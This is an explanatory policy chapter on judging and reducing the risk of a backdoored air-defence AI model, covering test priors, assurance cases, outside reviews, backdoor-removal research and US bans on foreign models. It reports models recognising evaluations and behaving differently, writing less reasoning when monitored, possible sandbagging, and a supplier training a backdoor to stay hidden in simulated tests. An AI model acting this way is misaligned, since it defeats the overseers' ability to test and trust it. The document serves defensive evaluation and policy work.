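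A ministry will not know which of these situations it is in, so it should estimate the probability of each separately before the scan. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the supplier is malicious and has designed around the scanner, and a 3% chance that an outsider who never saw the scanner poisoned an honest supplier's data. After a clean scan, the probability of outside poisoning falls to about 0.7%, but the probability of a malicious supplier is still about 2%. The ministry therefore has more reason to trust the supplier's data brokers, but almost no more reason to trust the supplier itself.

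A second scanner helps only if it can catch backdoors that the first one misses. If the two scanners' errors are unrelated, a second clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1.2% to about 0.3%, using the original figures. The 80% detection rate is itself a guess, because scanners have been measured on backdoors that researchers planted for testing.

### Where the prior comes from

No record of past purchases shows how many models had backdoors. The ministry would have to base its 5% estimate on intelligence about the supplier's ties to its government, that government's relations with the neighbour, and what the supplier would lose if caught. Known sabotage of other imported equipment offers a rough comparison, but it leaves out sabotage that nobody noticed. Specialists do not even agree on how to describe past attacks, as the TrojAI researchers' disagreement with Banerjee and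 Aarne showed.

Some people would refuse to estimate the probability that the supplier planted a backdoor. On the frequentist view of statistics, a probability describes how often something happens over many repetitions, and this supplier either planted a backdoor or it didn't. Officials may have the more practical worry that a committee's guess will look like a measurement once it reaches a minister's briefing. The probability of a backdoor may also depend on which scanner the ministry owns, unlike the share of people who have a disease, which doesn't depend on the doctor's test, because a saboteur may learn about the scanner before deciding whether and how to plant a backdoor.

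These are good reasons not to trust any single figure. They are weaker reasons for doing without figures, because a ministry that fields the model has judged the probability low enough, whether or not anyone wrote it down. It can at least see how much the answer depends on the guess. With the original scanner:

| Prior | After a clean scan | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 30% |
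| 20% | 5.3% | 67% |

The ministry can also start from the risk it will accept and work out the highest prior at which a clean scan is enough. If it will not field a model with more than a 1% chance of a backdoor, that threshold is about 4.3%. Officials who put the prior at 1% and 4% can both approve the model without settling their disagreement. A colleague who puts it at 10% cannot, so the three need better intelligence on whether the prior should be above or below the threshold.

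### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in trials as it would in battle, which is getting harder to defend for large language models. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning.

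A model that considers this possibility may not act on it, but the ministry can work out the worst case. Suppose its air-defence model is built on a language model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and suspects one in 96% of the 3,000 simulated raids. Only the other 120 raids then show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.5% instead of 0.1%. The ministry also could not be sure which 120 they were. Testers count suspicions by reading a model's written reasoning, and 凤凰网 also reports OpenAI's finding that agents write noticeably less of it when told they are being monitored.

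In one case, OpenAI found that models behaved worse in a test than in real use, although the obvious fear is the reverse. In a study published on 3 November, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behavior in a safety test called "Respecting warnings" with their behavior in similar situations in logs of real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of real uses.

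The model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered most. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions slipped into its input, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of them. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Still, when a model recognizes a test, the tester can't correct for that just by assuming that the true figures are worse.

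Anthropic has raised the more troubling possibility that a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform in a test, to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Business Standard). It might also sandbag because a person told it to. This is the more pressing concern for a weapons buyer, since that person could be the supplier.

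A malicious supplier can train even a small network like Palmas's to behave differently in tests, though the network can't reason about being evaluated. Simulated radar tracks are often cleaner than real ones. The supplier could train the network to misrank missiles only when the tracks contain the clutter and dropouts of a working radar, and every simulated raid would then show no sign of the backdoor. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares the military version to malware that stays inactive in a researcher's sandbox until it reaches a real target.

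The ministry can look for such giveaways itself by training a simple classifier to tell its simulated tracks from recordings made by its own radars. If the classifier succeeds, the supplier's network could make the same distinction, and the simulator needs improving. If it fails, the result is more encouraging, but peacetime recordings contain no real raid, so the network might still respond to something that only a war would produce.

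### Putting the evidence in one argument

By now the ministry has many results that bear on different questions, and it can organize them in an assurance case. Courtney quotes the Pentagon's definition of an assurance case as a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough to field in a specific range of circumstances. A useful case breaks its main claim into smaller ones and, for each, gives the evidence, the reason the evidence supports the claim, and the doubt that remains.

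For the air-defence model, the main claim might be that this version can safely recommend engagements to an officer defending the port, the power station and the air base against the neighbour's known missiles. If the ministry moved the system to a naval base, it would need a new case. With the invented figures used so far, and assuming that every test came out well, the smaller claims could look like this:

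| Claim | Evidence | Why it supports the claim | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in service is the one the ministry tested | Matching hashes | Nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash | Every update brings new weights |
| It ranks missiles correctly on the listed approaches | 216,000 simulated raids without a failure | The rule of three, applied to each approach | Unlisted formations; errors in the simulator |
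| It behaves in service as it did in trials | A classifier cannot tell simulated tracks from recorded ones | The model has little to react to | No recordings of a real raid |
| No outsider planted a backdoor through the data | A clean scan | The scanner catches most ordinary backdoors | About 0.7% |
| The supplier planted no backdoor | The same scan; weights without obfuscation; random numbers from the ministry | These conditions exclude the constructions proved undetectable | About 2%, since the supplier may know the scanner |

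The ministry needs the last two claims because its list of approaches is incomplete. If the second claim covered every raid the neighbour could mount, the last two would hardly matter, because a backdoor that never changes a ranking does no harm.

Writing the case out also shows how small doubts add up, which a reader who sees "95%" five times might miss. If the main claim depends on all five smaller ones, and the ministry is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 77% sure of the main claim when the doubts are unrelated. If the doubts are related, the figure may differ, but it cannot fall below 75%.

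An assurance case does not settle how much evidence is enough. Courtney reports that in the United States each service's testing authority sets its own thresholds, including which statistical methods count, how large a sample must be and which attacks testers must try. The Navy does not presume that a model is acceptable because the Air Force has certified it, even for a nearly identical job. A foreign ministry therefore has little reason to accept a certificate from the supplier's own armed forces, and should ask for the test data behind it.

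There is also pressure to deploy models quickly. A Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 calls for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, although permission to run software on military networks routinely takes three to six months. The memorandum says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A ministry that adopted the same timetable would have a month to rebuild the case for trusting each new set of weights.

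### How far an outside reviewer got

One of the fullest public examples of such an argument is the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, in which the developer judges its own models. The section rests on eight numbered claims and lists limitations. The report expresses confidence in words, calling severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive "very unlikely". That conclusion is built on four supporting claims, each rated only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining moderate evidence in this way is legitimate if the four lines of evidence could fail separately, but the combined case is weaker than it looks if one cause, such as models recognising tests, could undermine several of them together.

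Two of the claims address risks close to those a weapons buyer faces. The first is that the expected harm is low from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, as a backdoor does. Anthropic does not claim that its models are free of such misalignment, and it lists as a limitation that the misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The second claim is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

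METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's internal version, which contained examples missing from the public one. Most outsiders see less, but the three reviewers call their work relatively lightweight, and they based it on the report alone. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither.

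The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. The withheld examples gave them a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than the public evidence had.

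That last finding is relevant to any ministry that receives an edited safety report, because the developer chooses what to leave out and the omissions may not be neutral. In this case, there was a plausible reason for the omissions, but they still changed an informed reader's opinion for the worse.

METR has had deeper access at other times. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it saw internal documents, received written answers and interviewed staff. In a March 2026 review of a later report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly over test recognition, which it thought might weaken the company's evidence of good alignment. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. These reviews suggest that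 an outside reader can find gaps in an argument without running the models.

A reviewer given more access may still produce findings that others cannot easily check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic provided extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap. A ministry relying on such a review has to trust the reviewer's judgement instead of the supplier's, although the reviewer has less to gain from a favourable answer.

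METR's main reason for reassurance would not apply to the ministry's purchase. A general-purpose model needs considerable skill to cause a catastrophe against its developer's wishes, so limited ability is a safeguard, but the air-defence model could cause one just by ranking a single missile too low on a list. But its task is narrow enough for the ministry to test it directly on thousands of kinds of raid, while nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything it might be asked to do.

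## Cleaning or confining a model that cannot be cleared

If a ministry still has doubts about its air-defence model, its engineers can change the weights in the hope of destroying any backdoor, or leave the weights alone and limit the harm a bad recommendation can do. Both are alternatives to discarding the model or fielding it as delivered, and neither requires knowing whether a backdoor exists.

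Any change to the weights gives the file a new hash, so the earlier tests no longer apply and the ministry has to rerun its 216,000 simulated raids. The supplier may also refuse to support a model that someone else has modified.

### Why more training can miss a backdoor

The obvious treatment is to continue training on raids that the ministry trusts. At each step, the training algorithm adjusts the weight between two units of the network roughly like this:

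change in weight = −learning rate × signal from the first unit × error traced back to the second

Many networks consist of units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Suppose one unit responds only to a low approach from the north-east. If no trusted raid includes that approach, the unit always outputs zero, so training on those raids never changes the weights leading out of it. The ministry could train for months and leave the backdoor intact. Real backdoors are rarely so separate from the rest of the network, so retraining sometimes damages them by accident.

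The classic evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues, the source of the earlier example in which the year triggered insecure code. Standard safety training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, failed to remove the planted behaviour. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) by Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues cites that result and describes a related test. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of several language models and trained control copies on ordinary text. The backdoors in those copies kept working, but the extra training lasted only 20 steps, so a longer run might have had more effect.

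More training is a much better remedy for an honest supplier's accidental defect, because the ministry can add the missing examples directly.

Pruning removes parts of the network instead. Engineers run the model on trusted raids and delete the units that hardly respond, because a backdoor should lie idle until its trigger appears. But some idle units are useful, such as those that recognise a missile the neighbour has never fired in an exercise. An attacker can also train the backdoor into units that do ordinary work. Reese and colleagues report that in a TrojAI test on models that read street signs, attacks still succeeded 24% of the time after a simple form of pruning. Pruning also cut accuracy on ordinary pictures to 71% in backdoored models and 51% in clean ones, so using it as a precaution would have badly damaged a clean model.

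### Copying and forgetting

In distillation, engineers train a new network to imitate the old one in ordinary raids, as in the comparison test described earlier, and then deploy the copy. If none of those raids contains the trigger, the new network has no example of the hidden behaviour to copy. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, TrojAI's manager, Kristopher Reese, called distillation a "pretty reliable mitigation" for some triggers.

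The method fails if any of the ordinary raids resembles the trigger closely enough to activate the backdoor. It is also riskier if the new network starts from the same base model as the old one, because hidden behaviours can then pass to it through unrelated data. The new network also copies every fault the old one shows in ordinary raids, including the supplier's judgment of how much the port is worth.

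Selective Amnesia, which a TrojAI team developed, makes the model forget nearly everything. Engineers first retrain it on trusted inputs with random labels, which destroys its normal skill and, they hope, the backdoor. Then they restore the skill with a small set of correctly labelled inputs. The backdoor should not return, because that set contains no examples that would retrain it. But the backdoor may survive if the forgetting is incomplete, and the model may not relearn to recognise a rare missile that the small set omits. A model that ranks threats has no simple labels to randomise, so the ministry would have to adapt the method by training on random rankings.

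TrojAI scored such treatments by how much of the backdoor they removed and how much skill they preserved:

fidelity = [(attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before] × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

A treatment that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores about 0.85. Selective Amnesia did well on this measure. But the ministry cannot calculate this score for its own model, because measuring attack success requires the trigger. It could plant its own backdoor in a copy of the model and test whether the treatment removes it, but the result would be informative only if the two backdoors work in similar ways.

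### Removing a trigger nobody has found

Once engineers know the trigger, removal is more direct. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the poisoned model. One copy stays fixed and receives a prompt without the trigger. The other receives the same prompt with and without the trigger, and learns to give the fixed copy's answer both times. The method needs neither a clean reference model nor correct answers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) has the same aim and also assumes a known trigger. After a failure in combat, the ministry could use the first method to make the model rank a missile from the north-east as it would one from the south.

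Several groups have tried in 2026 to remove triggers they do not know, by planting a second backdoor and then removing it. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, started from the observation that different triggers for the same hidden behaviour change a model's internal values in similar directions. They took language models that complied with harmful requests when a trigger appeared and added a "dummy" trigger with the same effect. Next they trained the models to refuse despite the dummy trigger, using 200 examples for each stage. The original trigger largely stopped working as well. For one model, a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights, the attack success rates were:

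| Treatment | Nonsense string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Further training on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Pruning half of the fine-tuned weights | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

The defender has to guess correctly what the backdoor does. Iwahana and colleagues used a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, but this did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. A defence ministry can make a reasonable guess about an air-defence model, since it mainly fears that the model will rank a missile too low on its list of threats. It could teach the model to rank missiles lower whenever a made-up flight pattern appears, then teach it to stop. Nobody has shown that this works on a small network trained by reinforcement learning.

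Bouger and colleagues, at the French research institute Inria and the defence company Thales, found that removing one backdoor can also disable others that cause different behaviours, but not always. Training a Llama model to ignore the trigger for switching to German also disabled the triggers for switching to French and for changing capital letters. Two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", survived almost every removal aimed at another behaviour. All the planted triggers were strings of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd strings, which would be little help against a trigger such as a flight path.

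Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, claim their method needs no guess. They train the suspect model on harmless extra material, in this case science questions, then make it unlearn that material while it keeps training on its normal task. In three language models, the attack success rate fell from 93–99% to about 1%. Seven rival methods left it at 13–60%.

That comparison has no control model that received only the continued practice, so it does not isolate the effect of the unlearning. One of the seven competing defences, Locphylax, also plants and removes artificial triggers, much as Iwahana's team did, yet it left attack success at 13% to 27%. Either the details of the method matter a great deal or the results depend on which backdoors the testers plant. Iwahana's team also did not test an attacker who knows the defence and builds a backdoor that works differently inside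 the model.

As with scanners, a malicious supplier could test its backdoor against published cleaning methods before delivery. Cleaning is more promising against an outsider who poisoned an honest supplier's data. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved. Cleaning can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that no backdoor remains.

### Removal without detection

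In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that for some simple tasks, a defender can be certain of neutralising even an undetectable backdoor without looking for it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none.

The idea comes from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds numbers, wrapping round at some maximum as a clock does, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of its inputs. To add x and y safely, pick a random number u and calculate:

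x + y = P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) )

P is correct on all three uses at least 55% of the time. Repeating the calculation with fresh values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, though the user never finds out which inputs were faulty.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a defence for models whose correct answers form a nearly straight-line function of their inputs. To find the answer for a given input, they choose two other inputs that lie on a line with it. Each of the two, taken alone, is a typical random input and so is unlikely to activate a backdoor. They extend the line through the model's answers to these two inputs to estimate the answer for the original, repeat this several times, and take the median. The defence works even if the attacker chooses the original input, as a hostile neighbour would by choosing its missiles' flight path. The defence for decision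 trees described earlier lacks this protection because it assumes a random trigger.

The proofs also cover polynomials and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. For the trees, the method uses the suspect model only to identify which input patterns matter, then uses trusted data to work out how much each one matters.

The guarantee applies only when the task is simple, whatever the model looks like inside. Nobody has shown that the correct answers in language, image or air-raid tasks belong to any of these families, so the guarantee does not extend to the large networks that handle them. The proofs also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known range. The method also magnifies errors. For a straight-line function of 100 inputs, the basic version needs a model whose usual errors are 2,000 times smaller than the error the user will tolerate. For a quadratic,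 the factor is around 160,000, ignoring constants.

Palmas's hand-written rule nearly qualifies, because for any one type of drone the score is a weighted sum of distances. But a ministry that knew its task was that simple would use the rule and not need to buy a model.

The ministry could still use the idea without the proof by turning the rotation test described earlier into a defence. Engineers could show the model each live raid in nine random rotations and take a majority vote. A backdoor that responded to a 45-degree sector around the north-east would have about a 1 in 400 chance of affecting five or more of the nine. The vote would also override an accidental weakness in that direction. The method fails if hills or coastline make direction matter, or if the model works only with the site's real coordinates. It also doesn't stop a trigger made of drones in formation, because the formation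 rotates with everything else.

### Limiting what the model receives

If the ministry leaves the model's weights unchanged, it can still control the model's inputs. Disconnecting the system from outside networks stops leaks and remote commands, but not a trigger that arrives as a radar track. Withholding unnecessary information can also block some triggers, since a backdoor cannot respond to something the model never receives. If the ranking does not depend on the date, the country's name or the aircraft's transponder code, the ministry should leave them out.

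A filter can also check the inputs that remain. The simplest kind blocks known triggers. Kaneko points out that this is hopeless when the trigger is a general rule, because the attacker can produce a new example for each one blocked. Another kind shifts every track slightly at random and averages the model's answers. This can break a trigger that depends on exact values, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker can also corrupt the answers for all the neighbouring inputs. For example, if the trigger is an approach from the north-east, moving the track by 200 metres does not remove it.

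More complex filters examine the model's internal values as each input arrives. One TrojAI team trained such a filter on 288 sign-reading networks, half of them backdoored. The filter compared each new picture with 300 clean ones. Rejecting suspicious pictures left attack success at 20%, and correcting the internal values brought it down to 7%. The ministry would need its own collection of backdoored air-defence models to train a similar filter.

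The work closest to the ministry's case comes from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which used TrojAI's data to develop a kind of firewall for models trained by reinforcement learning. SIGNAL Media reports that the institute presented it at a Black Hat security conference, but gives no figures for how well the firewall works.

When a filter rejects a tax return, the tax office can leave it for a clerk, but an air-defence crew cannot delay its response to a missile. Something else must immediately rank any raid the filter rejects, or an enemy could disable the model just by setting off the filter.

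### Sensors, a second model and the officer

Independent sensors, such as an infrared camera alongside the radar, can help when the model would otherwise rely on false information, such as a decoy, a forged track, or a missile that the radar software has mistaken for a bird. They do not help when the model receives accurate information but ranks the threats badly. In a TrojAI simulation, for example, a vehicle drove at an obstacle even though its lidar data was accurate.

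*CleanGen* (2024) uses a second model, called the reference model, to protect a language model as it writes. Backdoored models tend to give the attacker's chosen words unusually high probability, so the method looks for suspicious words and replaces them with the reference model's. The reference model can be less capable than the model it protects, and in the tests it could even have a backdoor of its own, as long as the two models did not share triggers.

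Giving the two models different origins therefore matters more than finding a flawless second model, but it is hard to do. Two suppliers in different countries may buy tracks from the same broker, build on the same base model or train in the same simulator. Suppose each model misranks a certain missile in 5% of raids. If the failures are unrelated, both models fail together in 0.25% of raids. If four of those five points come from poisoned tracks that both suppliers used, the models fail together in at least 4% of raids, and the second model adds very little. Even without an attacker, the models may share a weakness because both learned from archives in which that missile hardly appears. An enemy that knows the shared weakness can exploit it in every raid.

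The cheapest independent check is a readable rule like Palmas's. It performed worse than the trained network, but it was not trained on anyone's data. The ministry could normally follow the model and raise an alarm whenever an object in the rule's top three falls below fifth place in the model's list. The rule could also take over when a filter rejects a raid. It would probably flag the cruise missile from the north-east once the missile was close, though a rule that ignores speed may flag a fast missile late.

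An officer with authority over engagement is more likely to stop a wrong shot than to catch a threat the model has ranked too low. The officer can refuse a recommendation to fire at an airliner, but if the model ranks a missile 30th on a list of 40, the officer has to notice the error within seconds. The officer can realistically do that only if a second display, such as one that sorts objects by time to impact, gets its data without passing through the model.

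### Building a model at home

Cleaning makes economic sense only if it costs much less than training a new model, as it does for a large language model. In experiments by Bouger and colleagues, a cleaning run used about 84 million tokens. Training a model with 8 billion weights from scratch, at 20 tokens per weight, would take 160 billion tokens.

For a network of the size Palmas trained, cleaning a foreign model loses most of the saving from not training one. To clean the model properly, the ministry needs trusted raid data, a realistic simulator, engineers who understand the network, and a full round of tests afterwards. With all of these, it could train its own model, unless it lacked the scarce data on real raids.

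Training a model domestically removes the risk that a foreign supplier rigs the random numbers or reverses the reward, but not the risk of poisoned public data or a compromised foreign base model. Reese and colleagues add that attackers can publish datasets under names that resemble trusted ones, and that insiders with legitimate access can plant triggers more easily than outsiders can. A ministry's own laboratory also has insiders. It may make more honest mistakes than an experienced foreign company, and the officer on duty would have the same few seconds to catch those mistakes.

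## Banning, inspecting or contracting with foreign suppliers

A ministry that cannot build its own model has to choose a supplier, and a supplier's nationality is one of the easiest things to check. The tests and proofs described so far take months and still leave doubt, so governments often use a model's origin in place of technical evidence. Since December 2025 the United States has done this in several laws and orders, most of which define forbidden models by who made them rather than by technical findings.

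### What the American rules cover

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which sets policy for the Pentagon, became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to remove from the department's systems any AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The ban also covers AI developed by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, and by any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds a stake of at least 20%. Contractors may not use these models in their work for the department.

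The section only required the Secretary to consider banning AI from other companies that are based in or controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or named on certain US government lists. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises the section as a ban on systems from those countries, but the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, does not automatically ban all of them. The automatic ban therefore does not cover Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, the model behind the main finding in two of the three coding studies described earlier.

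The Secretary can waive the prohibitions case by case on four grounds: scientific research, national security testing and analysis, operational activities such as counter-terrorism, and mission-critical functions. The Secretary must reduce the risk each waiver creates. The last two grounds could exempt many military uses from the ban.

Section 6604 covers the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days, until mid-February 2026, to write standards for removing DeepSeek, with exceptions for national security and research. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6604* does not require the director to publish the standards, so outsiders may not know whether they exist. The section names only the DeepSeek application and its successors, so it may not cover another company's product that runs a copy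 of DeepSeek's weights.

Section 1513 applies regardless of nationality. It requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to make contractors follow it. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must address poisoned data, tampering and insiders. The framework covers weights, source code, training methods and training data. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that the requirements will also become part of the certification scheme the Pentagon uses to assess its contractors' cybersecurity.

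The section requires a progress report to Congress in mid-June 2026 but sets no deadline for the framework itself. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a framework yet. The framework should help most when the supplier is honest but an outsider might corrupt its data or weights. A malicious supplier could meet every requirement for protecting its model from outsiders and still plant a backdoor itself.

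### An order with a vague phrase

A separate Department of Homeland Security order bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have. The department signed the order on 24 July 2026, by most accounts, and made it public on 19 October. Agencies must also remove third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026).

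The phrase presumably covers a product that runs DeepSeek's weights. It might also cover a model fine-tuned from those weights, a different model trained on DeepSeek's answers, or ordinary software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help. Press accounts of the order quote no definition. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) paraphrases the wording as "DeepSeek-based third-party tools", which would probably exclude the programmer's software. Agencies had 60 days after the order was issued to request an exception. If that period began on 24 July, it ended before most software vendors could have heard of the order.

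Most of the department's reasons concern leaks. DeepSeek stores data in China, collects personal information and receives whatever users type. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of these concerns would apply to American models too. The concerns about leaks do not apply to a copy of the weights on an agency's own sealed server. The order also warns that the models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries had blocked DeepSeek in February 2025, also over data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

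The legal basis for the order, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is not limited to rival states. The first order under the act, in September 2025, barred US intelligence agencies from using products of Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company (Mayer Brown, *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, 2025). That first order included no justification, according to Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains*. A foreign ministry that copied a list of such bans would be adopting US conclusions without the evidence for them.

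### The House report and the Huawei parallel

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Two of its 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, are to ban all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Democrats take control of both chambers in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the chairmen will no longer set their committees' agendas.

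China had already objected to the narrower DeepSeek order the day after it became public, according to the Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026).

The chairmen's main argument for acting early is that waiting would be expensive. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

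This argument is good for an economy in which thousands of companies choose their own software, but weaker for the air-defence ministry, which has one model on its own servers and knows where it is. Replacing that model would still mean buying another, connecting it to the radars, repeating the 216,000 simulated raids and retraining the officers. Designing the system so that one model can replace another, as Ukraine does, would limit this work and expense.

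### What a ban assumes

A ban on models from certain countries makes sense if origin predicts sabotage, officials can tell where a model came from, and buyers have alternatives.

The House report warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect how Chinese models differ. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this "a bit handwavy", because hard-to-detect risks probably exist in any AI system. Uren is right about detection, but suppliers differ in motive and in what their governments can force them to do, so a ministry can reasonably consider origin when it estimates the risk before testing.

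In the earlier invented example, there was a 2% chance that the supplier was malicious and had designed around the scanner, and a 3% chance that an outsider had poisoned its data. Suppose a company in a friendly country has only a 0.2% chance of being malicious but buys its radar tracks from the same brokers. After a clean scan, the probability of a backdoor is about 2.7% for the original supplier and 0.9% for the friendly one. A ministry that accepts a risk of up to 1% would buy from the friendly company, purely because of its origin. About three-quarters of the friendly company's remaining risk would come from poisoned data, which a ban on the original supplier would not reduce.

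Those estimates have little evidence behind them. There is no public case of a government planting a backdoor in a decision model that it let a company export. The unequal results in the coding tests fit censorship training better than sabotage. The best-documented precedent in other equipment was the work of the CIA and West German intelligence, rather than the countries usually suspected. From 1970 the two agencies secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and sold rigged devices to governments around the world, including allies. Journalists revealed the full story only in 2020. A ban based on the supplier's nationality would have let those machines through, since Switzerland was neutral.

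Tracing a model's origin is also difficult. Cursor, an American coding company, built its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that SpaceX bought Cursor in August and that Cursor plans to explore phasing out Chinese models. SpaceX is among the companies with which the Pentagon announced AI agreements in May. A defence supplier can therefore quickly come to own a model built on a Chinese one, though these facts do not show that Composer 2 is in any Pentagon system.

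The House report also says that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models comes from capabilities extracted from American ones, and that American data-labelling companies supply training data to Chinese developers. A poisoned dataset could therefore reach models in both countries. DoorDash, a delivery company that uses Chinese models, told the committees that it validates model files with cryptographic hashes, but this check does not show what a model was derived from.

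The report also acknowledges that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an online service. Uren adds that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American requests through the routing service OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens. That figure leaves out companies running models on their own machines and is weak evidence about weapons, but it shows how expensive a broad ban could be.

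Most states that banned a foreign supplier would have to replace it with another. Poland, NATO's biggest arms importer from 2021 to 2025, signed a five-year deal worth about $300 million for Palantir's Maven on 27 November. Its defence minister said no European provider could match the system, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. He also promised that Poland would keep the servers, the data and "all the keys". *This Week in Palantalk* notes that nobody has independently verified this, and that keeping the servers in Poland does not determine who writes and updates the software.

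A temporary ban is easiest to defend when the supplier's home government is close to the likely enemy, the model could cause a catastrophe, and an acceptable substitute exists. All three may be true of the air-defence model. The case for banning a tool that schedules lorry maintenance is much weaker.

### An American supply chain risk

In March 2026 the Pentagon used the 2018 act against Anthropic, an American company with a $200 million defence contract. Anthropic had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use" of its model Claude. When Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or use in fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred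 contractors from using them in defence work.

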